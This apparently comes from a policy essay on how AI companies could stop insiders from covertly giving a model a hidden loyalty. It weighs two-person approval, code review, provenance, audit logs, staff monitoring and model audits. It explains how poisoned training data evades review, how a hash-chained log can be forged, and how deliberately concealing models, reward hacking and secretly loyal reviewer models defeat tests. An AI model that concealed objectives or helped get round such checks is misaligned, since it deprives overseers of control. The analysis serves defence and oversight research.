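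ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. Large frauds may also need more people. Two people who split $125,000 get $62,500 each, only slightly more than the median lone fraudster takes, so the typical pair doesn't seem to gain much per person for the added risk of trusting someone else.

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, which supports the idea that colleagues are an important safeguard, though the typical fraud still lasted 12 months. Staff at an AI company may lack some of the clues that a fraudster's colleagues have. The most common warning sign, seen in 39 per cent of the perpetrators, was living beyond their means, but an engineer who changes a model out of conviction has no stolen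 money to spend.

Investigators blamed 19 per cent of the frauds mainly on somebody overriding an existing control, and a third on a lack of controls. Employers cannot rely on screening recruits either, because 88 per cent of the background checks run on future fraudsters found nothing worrying.

ACFE compared fraud losses with and without 18 kinds of control, but separation of duties wasn't one of them. The closest was job rotation or compulsory holiday, which makes a fraudster hand his work to someone else from time to time. Organisations with this control had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for those without it. The two groups probably differ in other ways, so the control may not have caused the whole gap. But job rotation is a plausible defence against collusion in particular, because a plotter who has won over one approver loses that advantage when the approver moves to another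 job.

The sample behind the 49 per cent figure contains only discovered frauds, so we can't tell from it how often dishonest employees team up. Suppose individuals committed 100 frauds and groups committed another 100. If investigators uncovered 60 of the individual frauds and 20 of the group frauds, groups would account for a quarter of the known cases, although they committed half of all frauds. If groups were easier to catch and the numbers were reversed, they would account for three-quarters.

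ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had worked on, provided they had finished it and were reasonably sure who was responsible. Because groups tend to steal more, this probably makes collusion look more common than it is, even among discovered frauds. But the data also leave out groups that hid well enough to avoid investigation, which makes collusion look less common than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

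The study also has no record of employees who could have colluded and didn't, or who refused when a colleague asked, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a second person will agree to join a plot. The earlier estimate of recruitment used an invented figure for this chance. The study does show that collusion between employees in ordinary workplaces makes up a large share of investigators' cases, so a company shouldn't assume that requiring a second signature will prevent a conspiracy.

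### What AI developers have promised

The leading AI companies' published commitments cover copying a model's weights more fully than changing the model. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights file does little to stop a researcher from altering training examples. A thief can copy the weights without a release, so two-person approval for releases does nothing to prevent theft.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard of May 2025 includes two-party authorisation for access to model weights. The standard covers attempts by insiders such as salespeople to steal the weights, but it excludes "sophisticated" insiders, such as researchers who work with the weights every day. The second approval might still stop such a researcher, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would.

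In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of that standard, to focus on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The company also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so a gap in its insider controls wouldn't necessarily oblige it to stop.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a rule about changing models. For models that reach its "High" capability level, it calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. That could cover the deployment system and the training software. Whether it covers training examples or a system prompt depends on how OpenAI interprets "infrastructure".

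The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels, with higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Those levels concern theft, so a company could meet one of them and still let a single employee change what a model learns.

These are promises, and no independent audit of two-person controls at any of the three companies appears to be public. The NSA's experience suggests that an auditor should ask for the number of people with each permission before and after a reform, and for a chance to try to bypass the controls. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from the US intelligence agencies test the companies' infrastructure and that private security firms try to poison frontier models. Such tests would give better evidence than a policy document, especially if the testers started with an ordinary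 employee's permissions.

### Delay and rubber stamps

Researchers can reasonably object that a second approval for each experiment would slow them down, since they make progress by trying many things quickly. The approval could also become a formality. Suppose 300 researchers each start four experiments a day, and a careful reading of each request takes ten minutes. The company would need 25 people reading requests eight hours a day. If one request in 100,000 were malicious, each reader would work for more than eight years on average before seeing one. Few people could stay alert for that long, and managers would soon question whether each request needed ten minutes.

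The NSA faced a version of this problem. It told the auditors that its needs changed daily with world events and that it had to balance security against its mission. These demands may partly explain why the number of privileged users grew again, although the auditors blamed the agency's lack of a plan.

Most experiments never reach a user, so a company that keeps experimental copies apart from the official model can require a second person's approval only for a few consequential actions. These would include adding data to the shared post-training mix, choosing the checkpoint that the next training stage starts from, installing a model or a system prompt, and changing who may approve these actions. If there were ten such actions a week and each took two hours to check, the checks would take about half of one employee's time.

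I think this reply mostly succeeds against the complaint about delay.

Requiring a second person's approval only for consequential actions doesn't fully prevent rubber-stamping, because one such action can include many small ones. A release might combine thousands of edits to code and data, and the person who approves it may not have examined any of them. It also isn't always clear beforehand which edits matter. The reward that made ChatGPT mention goblins so often was for one optional personality, so a sensible manager might not have required a second person to approve it.

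## Code review and control of changes

Whoever approves a release relies on other people having checked the thousands of smaller changes in it. For software, this check is called code review. An engineer proposes a change (often called a pull request), and a colleague reads the lines it would add and remove, then approves or rejects it. Companies do this mainly to catch honest mistakes. It also makes it harder for an insider to change the product covertly, but only if the reviewer can understand the change and the company runs only approved code.

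### What a reviewer can read

Suppose a training engineer changes a filter so that it discards documents shorter than 100 words instead of 50. The reviewer sees the old line and the new one, and can ask why the limit changed. The engineer then switches the post-training run to a new dataset with 200,000 examples. The reviewer also sees one changed line, but it contains only a file name. Reading the examples at 30 seconds each would take one reviewer about 42 working weeks.

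The reviewer could read a sample instead. If somebody had altered 250 of the examples, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them a little under half the time, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as wrong.

Reviewers can only partly check reward signals. They can read the program that collects the scores and the guidelines for the labellers, but if a second model supplies the scores, they depend on that model's weights. Weights are even harder to review. A tool can list which of a model's 32 billion weights changed, but a reviewer can't tell from the list what the model will now do. Banerjee and Aarne similarly note that security tools can flag a modification to code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace.

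Someone reviewing data or a reward therefore needs other evidence, such as where it came from and how it changes a small test model.

### From approval to the running program

After code is approved, a build system turns it into a program, which servers then load. As with signatures on a model, code review adds a person to the minimum group only if the servers reject any program that wasn't built from reviewed code.

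Google built such a refusal into Borg, the system that runs software across its data centres. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process each change goes through. At least one engineer other than the author must approve the change. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate listing the sources, the build settings and the program's hash. This certificate, called the program's provenance, is a verifiable record of what the program was made from.

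Before Borg runs a program, it checks the program against the rules for that service. A program that fails doesn't start, even if the employee who tried to run it has permission to start programs. An automatic process also checks running programs at least once a day.

A program's startup settings go through the same review as code, so a company that kept its system prompts there would have changes to them reviewed too. Changes to a service's rules also require review, which narrows the gap described earlier, where an administrator could rewrite the approval rules alone.

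Google (2019) credits the system with reducing insider risk, though this is the company's own assessment. The system's stated purpose is to restrain employees acting alone, so two employees working together could still get a bad change through.

Services that can't reach sensitive data are an exception and may run under looser rules or none. In an emergency, a single engineer can also override the check by giving a written reason. Google then logs the details, keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both its central security team and the team that owns the service.

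Another exception, more important for AI, is the iterative development of machine-learning code. Google lists it among a few kinds of work that human review before deployment doesn't suit. Google uses other controls there but doesn't explain them. Outsiders therefore can't assume that Google's best-documented protection against a lone insider covers the work that gives a model its loyalties. Gemini's training may well have good safeguards, though, and the servers that answer users may be fully covered by the review requirement.

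### Provenance for data and checkpoints

Some key ideas in Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public framework, came from Google's system. SLSA sets out levels of protection against tampering, which a company can adopt one at a time.

SLSA has one set of levels for how a company builds its software. SLSA's *Build* requires a record of how the company made the program at level 1, a build service that signs that record at level 2, and a service that withstands tampering during the build at level 3. A second set, which SLSA (2025) introduced in version 1.2, covers the source code. Its lowest level requires the company to keep old versions, and its highest, level 4, requires approval by two trusted people. SLSA's *Source* requires them to approve the final version, so an author can't slip in another edit after the review.

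Some of these protections would work for a model and others wouldn't.

| Protection | Software | Training data | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes made after approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing it to its origins | Yes | Partly; strangers wrote most web text | Yes, if the company records every input |
| Reading the change before approving it | Yes | Only a sample | No |
| Remaking it to check the record | Often | Yes, if the company kept the raw material | Rarely |

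Tracing a checkpoint to its origins could be very useful for catching unapproved training data. *Threats & mitigations*, from an older version of the SLSA framework, describes an adversary who runs unofficial, experimental code through the official build process. The checker rejects the result because its record names the wrong source. A company's servers could likewise reject a checkpoint whose record named an experimental dataset. An insider would then have to get altered examples into the official dataset, where more people might see them. If he succeeded, this check would miss the change because the record would correctly name the official dataset.

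A checkpoint's record is also harder to verify independently than an ordinary program's. A suspicious colleague can often rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the existing file, but repeating a frontier training run would tie up scarce hardware for weeks. Even a faithful repeat would rarely produce an identical file, because processors working in parallel add numbers in different orders and the small rounding differences accumulate.

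SLSA requires readable comparisons of changes only for plain text. For other files, it recommends some understandable substitute. So a company could have two people approve a change to a checkpoint even if neither could tell what the change did.

A SLSA level also covers a product but not the components that went into it. This is a serious gap for AI models, which often learn from the outputs of earlier models. A complete record of a new model's training wouldn't reveal a loyalty that it picked up from an earlier model.

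SLSA doesn't try to stop conspiracies. Its *Source integrity threats*, from an earlier draft, lists collusion between two trusted people to write and approve a bad change as out of scope. Even perfect compliance at level 4 would therefore raise the minimum number of insiders needed only to two.

### How often reviewers catch a flaw

The second person reviewing a change may not need to be a conspirator if reviewers often miss problems in code. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and on average they found about a third. More experienced developers weren't reliably better.

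*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz et al., 2021) tested whether 146 people could spot code that didn't handle its input safely, a common and well-understood mistake. Sixty of them failed to find the flaw even after a warning that it was there. *Less Is More* (2022), a study of 150 participants by the same research group, found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a flaw. Giving them a checklist as well added no significant benefit.

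These participants were reviewing unfamiliar code for strangers. A colleague who knows the project should do better, but may read less carefully because he trusts the author. The flaws were also ordinary mistakes that nobody had disguised. In a controversial experiment, researchers sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Two-person review caught most but not all of these changes, according to an old draft of SLSA.

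Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* is the test closest to the work of an AI company. Three frontier models, and people assisted by a model, audited machine-learning research projects, some of which contained deliberate faults. The people had 15 minutes to read a project's paper and 105 minutes to examine its code.

Given one sabotaged project and one honest project at random, the best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its first proposed repair was right for 42 per cent of the sabotaged projects, and one of its top five was right for 53 per cent. A company would struggle to act on suspicions like these, since many would fall on honest researchers.

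Even mediocre detection makes a plan that needs several bad changes risky. If reviewers catch a deliberate fault half the time and the reviews are independent, an insider has a one in two chance of getting one bad change past them, but only a one in eight chance of getting three past them. Each change is also recorded under the insider's name, unlike a flaw in a document that the company collected from the web.

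### The patient contributor to XZ Utils

Reviewers judge the author as well as the code, and an author can set out to earn their trust. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance on XZ Utils, a free file-compression tool that many Linux systems include. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements.

In 2022, accounts with little history complained about slow progress on XZ Utils, an open-source compression project, and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin had written that he had limited capacity and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Many investigators suspect that the same person or group ran these accounts. By 2023 a contributor using the name Jia Tan was publishing official releases, and a release in February 2024 contained a hidden backdoor.

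Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who didn't work on XZ Utils, found the backdoor about five weeks later. He had investigated why logging in to a test machine took roughly half a second longer than it should. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the altered tool had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers use. No one has yet publicly confirmed who Jia Tan was.

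A second reviewer might have helped, but a two-person rule needs two people with time to do the work, and the only other maintainer was an overstretched volunteer whom the attacker had spent two years befriending. By the end the attacker was effectively the producer, so a draft of SLSA lists the case as one of a reputable producer deliberately publishing malicious code, a problem the framework doesn't solve.

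An AI company can interview its staff and knows their real names, so it should be harder to infiltrate than a volunteer project. But even a large company can have an obscure tool that only one or two people understand, and if that tool prepares training data, having many staff elsewhere offers little protection. Freund's discovery also depended on a slowdown, whereas a disloyal model would normally run at the same speed as the original, because changing the values of a model's weights doesn't change how many there are.

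### Whether human review keeps pace

AI coding tools can stretch reviewers in a well-staffed company too. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

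| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes proposed per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers did more work overall, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that no human reviewed also rose, from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of unreviewed changes must have grown roughly ninefold.

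He and colleagues found that the company's developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and that follow-up repairs did not rise. They warn that both measures miss many defects. The results give some reassurance about accidents but almost none about sabotage, because a saboteur would try to write a change that nobody has a reason to reverse.

One business software company can't represent the AI industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found less cause for concern. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The review rate for changes with signs of AI use was about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally. For accounts that submitted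 changes in bulk, the rate was below 30 per cent.

By June 2026 the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36 per cent for changes with it. The drop may partly reflect cleaner code, but some staff at frontier companies openly say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

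One proposal is for independent auditors to pick research projects and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody can explain a project, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on it. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Nobody has yet tried this at a frontier company.

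The proposal addresses a general loss of understanding and would be a weak defence against a plot. One bad project among a thousand would probably escape 17 random audits. A team also passes if each important aspect can be explained by at least one member, and an insider who planted something would understand his own work well. The audit would be more useful against covert changes if the approver also had to explain what he had approved.

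### AI as the second reader

Developers already delegate much of this reading to AI. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39 to 46 per cent of respondents used AI to write review comments that a person then checked, and 13 to 23 per cent let it comment on its own. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention.

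An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without getting bored. In Redwood Research's test, the best model did well enough to be worth running, particularly where a change would otherwise be approved without comment. An AI reviewer could also read a whole post-training dataset, although the Phantom Transfer experiment suggests it might still miss the altered examples.

The main drawback of AI review is that different reviewers may make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of deliberate faults. Both will miss the same fault 16 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the figure could stay at 40 per cent, in which case the second review would add nothing. Shared blind spots are also a concern when one model both writes and reviews the code. Using models from different developers might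 help, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

A company that relies on one AI reviewer also gives great power to whoever controls that reviewer. Someone who could edit the reviewer's instructions could weaken every review at once, which no human reviewer could do. If the reviewing model were secretly loyal to somebody, it might approve changes that would pass the loyalty on to its successor.

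Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. Accepting an AI's approval as the second signature would also reduce the minimum number of insiders for that change from two to one, because an engineer would need no other person's permission. A company can avoid this by letting the AI reject changes but not approve them, and by requiring two people to agree before anyone alters the AI's instructions.

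## Audit logs and the monitoring of staff

A company that requires two people to approve a change also needs a record of who they were. An audit log records who did what in a system, and when. It doesn't block anything, so an engineer with permission to replace a model can still replace it. But somebody may later read the log, discover the change and trace it to the person who made it. Some people who expect this may decide not to make such a change.

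An audit log has to be complete. If a company records changes to its deployment system but not to its datasets, an insider who works on datasets can change them without leaving a record. The people whose actions are logged also have to be unable to alter the log, or an administrator could make a change and then delete the evidence. Finally, somebody has to read it. If 2,000 employees each generated 5,000 entries a day, the log would grow by 10 million entries a day, so software would have to choose the few that a person would read.

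Even a good log records only the account that made a change. When several engineers share an account, or an engineer's AI agents act under the engineer's name, the log may not show who decided to make the change.

### Three linked entries

A company can make later tampering with a log visible by using the same kind of hash that protects a file of weights. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its text and that earlier hash. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters (a full SHA-256 hash is usually written with 64).

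| Entry | What happened | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Lena adds a dataset | none | 4b1e |
| 2 | 09:20 Ravi approves the dataset | 4b1e | 90c7 |
| 3 | 11:05 Tom starts a training run | 90c7 | d35a |

Suppose Ravi later edits entry 2 to say that Lena approved the dataset. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets a different result, perhaps 1f68, while entry 3 still contains 90c7. The mismatch shows that somebody changed entry 2 after Tom started his run.

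If Ravi can edit the whole log, he can also put 1f68 into entry 3 and recalculate its hash, which might become 77b2. All three entries then match, and nothing in the log reveals the forgery. He could also delete entry 3, leaving two entries that match.

The company therefore needs a copy on a separate system that Ravi can't edit. If that system holds the last hash, d35a, the forged log won't match it. The hash alone shows only that something changed, so the company would need a copy of all the entries to see the original text. Ravi could still alter anything written since the last copy, so if the company copies its log once a day, he has up to a day to alter a new entry.

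If someone other than the administrator controls an independent copy of the audit logs, it takes two people to change the model and erase the evidence. The copy doesn't raise the minimum number of people needed just to change the model, because one administrator may still be able to do that alone.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Google had extensive logs when one of its engineers began stealing from it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the company recorded employees' network activity, including file transfers to online storage, and monitored certain data transfers. It also collected badge and login records, which automated tools and human analysts checked for signs of malicious activity.

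Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. From 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files, although the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gave the figure as 500. They contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. His job gave him access to this information, so he could read it without anyone's help.

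Google detected none of this at the time, but it did detect a later upload, which Ding made from China on 2 December 2023. Six days afterwards, he told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave the company. He signed a statement saying that he had deleted everything, and he didn't mention the earlier files. According to the US Justice Department, trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after signing the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned.

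On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. The Wire China reports that Google was tipped off. Google suspended his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the year of uploads, 19 months after the first one. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says Google detected the theft, but its monitoring had caught only the last upload.

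The evidence was already in the log, but nobody had looked for it. If the investigator who interviewed Ding on 8 December had searched his history that day, the search would presumably have found the uploads three weeks sooner. How long a company keeps its logs also matters. If Google had deleted records after a year, its search would have missed the first seven months of uploads.

Google's investigators also watched footage from the building's entrance and saw another employee scan Ding's badge on three days in December when he was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this. Nobody had altered the badge records, but they wrongly showed Ding entering the building on those days. The indictment gives no sign that the employee reported the request before investigators saw the footage. This is only one case, but it suggests that a colleague may do an odd favour without asking many questions.

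Ding was convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

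The judge's descriptions of the theft differ. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the August ruling, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him calling it a "systematic, brazen effort" at the sentencing. If the August description is more accurate, the 19 months are more worrying, because a careful thief might have avoided detection for longer.

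### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

No court has upheld xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code related to Grok. It later narrowed the case mostly to Li. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* describes xAI's claim that Li discussed confidential information about Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's trade secrets.

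On 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit for good. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. The ruling didn't settle xAI's separate case against Li. Chen (2026) notes in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* that xAI had sued a former employee a month before it sued OpenAI. No final ruling in that case appears to be public.

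### Why altering a model leaves different traces

Both cases are about copying information, and neither man is accused of altering a model. They still show why it would be unwise to assume that all staff with sensitive access are loyal, or that a company with good logs will quickly notice when one isn't. But they aren't evidence of how many people it would take to alter a model, because a thief doesn't need a reviewer or release engineer to accept what he has done.

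A theft is also easier to recognise in a log than tampering with training data. Few engineers have a good reason to send hundreds of confidential files to a personal account, so software can look for that. An engineer who adds harmful examples to a training set leaves a log entry that looks like ordinary work, and an investigator would need some reason to suspect the model or the engineer to find it.

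However, logs may be more useful after an alteration than after a theft. Google couldn't be sure of recovering every copy of what Ding took, but a company that discovers a disloyal model can use its logs to find out when the change was made, return to an earlier checkpoint and examine everything else the same person touched. To do this, the company has to keep its logs for at least as long as it keeps any model descended from the altered one.

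### Vetting and supervision

Companies also try to avoid hiring disloyal people. Before someone starts, an employer can confirm their identity, qualifications and past jobs, check for a criminal record, and sometimes look into debts or foreign ties. For secret work, governments also interview friends and neighbours, and some agencies use lie-detector tests.

These checks look at a person's past, but a person may become disloyal later. Ding began the uploads three years after he joined Google, and the emails about a job at a Chinese start-up began a few weeks after the first uploads. He probably had no such plan in 2019, so a check that year could hardly have found one. The survey of fraud investigators also showed that most background checks on future fraudsters find nothing worrying.

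Lie-detector tests, which are more intrusive, also have a poor record. Ana Montes passed one while she was spying for Cuba. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that the tests were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

Continuing supervision is meant to catch changes in staff after they are first vetted. The US government has been replacing the reinvestigations it does every five or ten years with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. A company can't see most of those records, but it can monitor its own systems. Large employers often have an insider-risk team of security, personnel and legal staff. The team receives reports from colleagues, looks into unusual activity and decides whether to speak to someone or restrict their access. It might pay particular attention to people who have just resigned, though Ding had finished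 most of his copying nearly eight months before he resigned.

There appears to be no public study of how often vetting or monitoring has stopped someone from altering an AI model. Even for ordinary theft, the effect is hard to measure because serious cases are rare, employers never learn what rejected applicants would have done, and nobody can count the people whom monitoring deterred. The case for an insider-risk team rests mostly on examples like Ding's, where a person's report gave investigators a reason to open the logs. Staff at OpenAI also found the recording device without an alert from software.

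### Twenty false alarms

When very few employees are malicious, automated monitoring can also flag far more innocent people than malicious ones. In an example with invented figures, a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are malicious, and its software flags 90 per cent of malicious employees and 1 per cent of innocent ones. It would flag about 20 innocent employees and at most two malicious ones.

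On average, the software will flag 1.8 of the 2 malicious employees (2 × 0.9) and about 20 of the 1,998 innocent ones (1,998 × 0.01). Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 22 people flagged are malicious, even though the software sounds very accurate. If it assesses everyone every month, it will produce about 240 false alarms a year.

The company could make the software less sensitive. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent but also cuts detection to 50 per cent. The software would then flag about two innocent people and one malicious person on average, which is far easier to investigate, but it would miss half of the malicious staff.

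An investigator who deals with eleven innocent people for every malicious one will hear mostly true explanations and may come to expect them. It isn't known how many alarms Google's investigators were handling in December 2023, but they seem to have treated Ding's upload as a minor breach. The software had flagged the upload, but the person who followed up didn't look far enough. One remedy is a rule requiring a search of the employee's full history after any confirmed transfer of confidential files, however good the explanation.

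Monitoring works better against groups, because each member can give the plot away. If monitoring software has a 90 per cent chance of catching each of two plotters, independently of the other, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. A detection rate of 20 per cent may be more realistic for someone altering a model, because the work looks ordinary. At that rate, the software would have a 36 per cent chance of catching at least one member of a pair, and a 59 per cent chance for a group of four. An investigator would still have to recognise that the alarm was real.

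### What monitoring costs the staff

Monitoring mainly affects people who have done nothing wrong. A company that reads messages and tracks browsing will learn about its employees' health, politics and job searches, and an investigator may question the 20 people wrongly flagged. Researchers who dislike being watched can often find work elsewhere.

A company might also suspect employees because of their nationality. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 employees, including one of the two malicious ones, come from one country. Employees from that country are then nearly six times as likely to be malicious as everyone else. But if the company investigated all 300, it would question 299 innocent people and miss the other malicious employee. Montes was an American citizen, so checks aimed at foreigners would have missed her.

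Governments have harmed people by making this mistake. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department set out to find economic espionage and charged a number of academics. One was Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors accused of hiding ties to a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him of every charge (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). Ding claimed that prosecutors in his own case had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but the judge rejected the claim, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Google's practice of limiting network access for anyone travelling to certain countries is fairer than suspecting people by origin, because it depends on where an employee is.

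Unfair suspicion also weakens security. Employees who feel distrusted have less reason to help the company, and tips from colleagues are one of the best ways to uncover a plot. Monitoring can discourage tips more directly if staff think it will reveal who has spoken to a regulator or a journalist. A plotter who controls the monitoring could use it to identify a witness before anyone else hears the witness's account.

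A company can avoid much of this harm by choosing carefully what it records. A complete log of who changed datasets, rewards, checkpoints and prompts covers the actions that matter for protecting a model's loyalties and reveals little about anyone's private life. Reading everyone's messages might occasionally expose a plot, but the people involved could just as easily talk in person. The extra security is probably too small to justify the damage to trust, except when an investigation has already found evidence against a particular person. A company should also give staff a channel for reporting concerns that their managers can't monitor, regardless of how well the law protects those who use it.

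## Testing the finished model for a hidden loyalty

An audit log can record who changed a model, but someone has to examine the model to learn what the change did. If a company requires such a test before release, the people behind a covert change also have to get past the testers. They might mislead the testers, for example by giving them a clean copy, though comparing its hash with the released model's would expose the swap. They might also recruit a tester, or give the model a loyalty that the tests don't detect.

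### When a test adds a conspirator

If the servers reject any model without a tester's signature, the smallest group that could carry out the plot needs one more set of permissions. Whether it also needs another person who knows about the plot depends on how well the test detects a hidden loyalty.

Suppose again that one in five people approached would report the plot and the rest would join. A plotter who tries to recruit the tester then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the test catches 60 per cent of hidden loyalties, he would succeed only 40 per cent of the time by saying nothing, so he does better to recruit. If the test catches only 10 per cent, he would succeed 90 per cent of the time by saying nothing and letting the tester approve the model in good faith. So a test gives the plotters a reason to bring in another person only when it is more likely to catch them than the tester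 is to report them.

A company may also have fewer independent testers than it thinks. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents at frontier companies now generate the data and simulated environments for tests, and filter, summarise and analyse the results. As with AI code review, one person who can edit an agent's instructions could influence every tester who relies on that agent.

### Conversation, weights and training data

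Anyone who can use a model can test it by talking to it, and outsiders often have no other way to test it. With access to the weights, a tester can also study the numbers inside the model as it processes a text, looking for signs of a concept unrelated to the text. With access to the training data, a tester can search for the examples that produced the model's behaviour.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of using the first two kinds of access in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

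The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It also relied on conversation, with a second model writing varied openings for the suspect model to continue. But tests by conversation alone missed narrow loyalties in models that Lamerton and Roger built.

Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. Tools for examining a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of easier models, but made the investigator slightly less successful on the harder ones. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

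But the investigator often had good evidence and misread it. For example, when a model was hiding a habit of cheating on programming tests, one tool's output pointed directly to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, so a stronger model might get more out of the same tools.

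AuditBench didn't test access to the training data, but Lamerton and Roger did. They had an AI monitor rate 100 random examples from each of several datasets. Where about 12 per cent of the examples were planted, five of the seven it rated most suspicious were planted. Where about 3 per cent were planted, one of the three it rated most suspicious was. These results are enough to start an investigation, and the method worked better than questioning the finished models.

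But an insider might need far fewer examples than that, so the monitor would have to read the whole dataset and might still miss them, as in the Phantom Transfer experiment.

### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which introduced a way to test how good auditors are. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective, and teams who don't know what it is try to discover it. In the paper, the hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers want. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found it.

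Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent. The teams also knew that the aim was to uncover a hidden goal, whereas a company's testers usually examine a model that probably doesn't have one. And the hidden goal was reward hacking, which isn't loyalty to a person or group. The game therefore shows that skilled people can uncover a concealed objective, but not how often they would uncover a loyalty.

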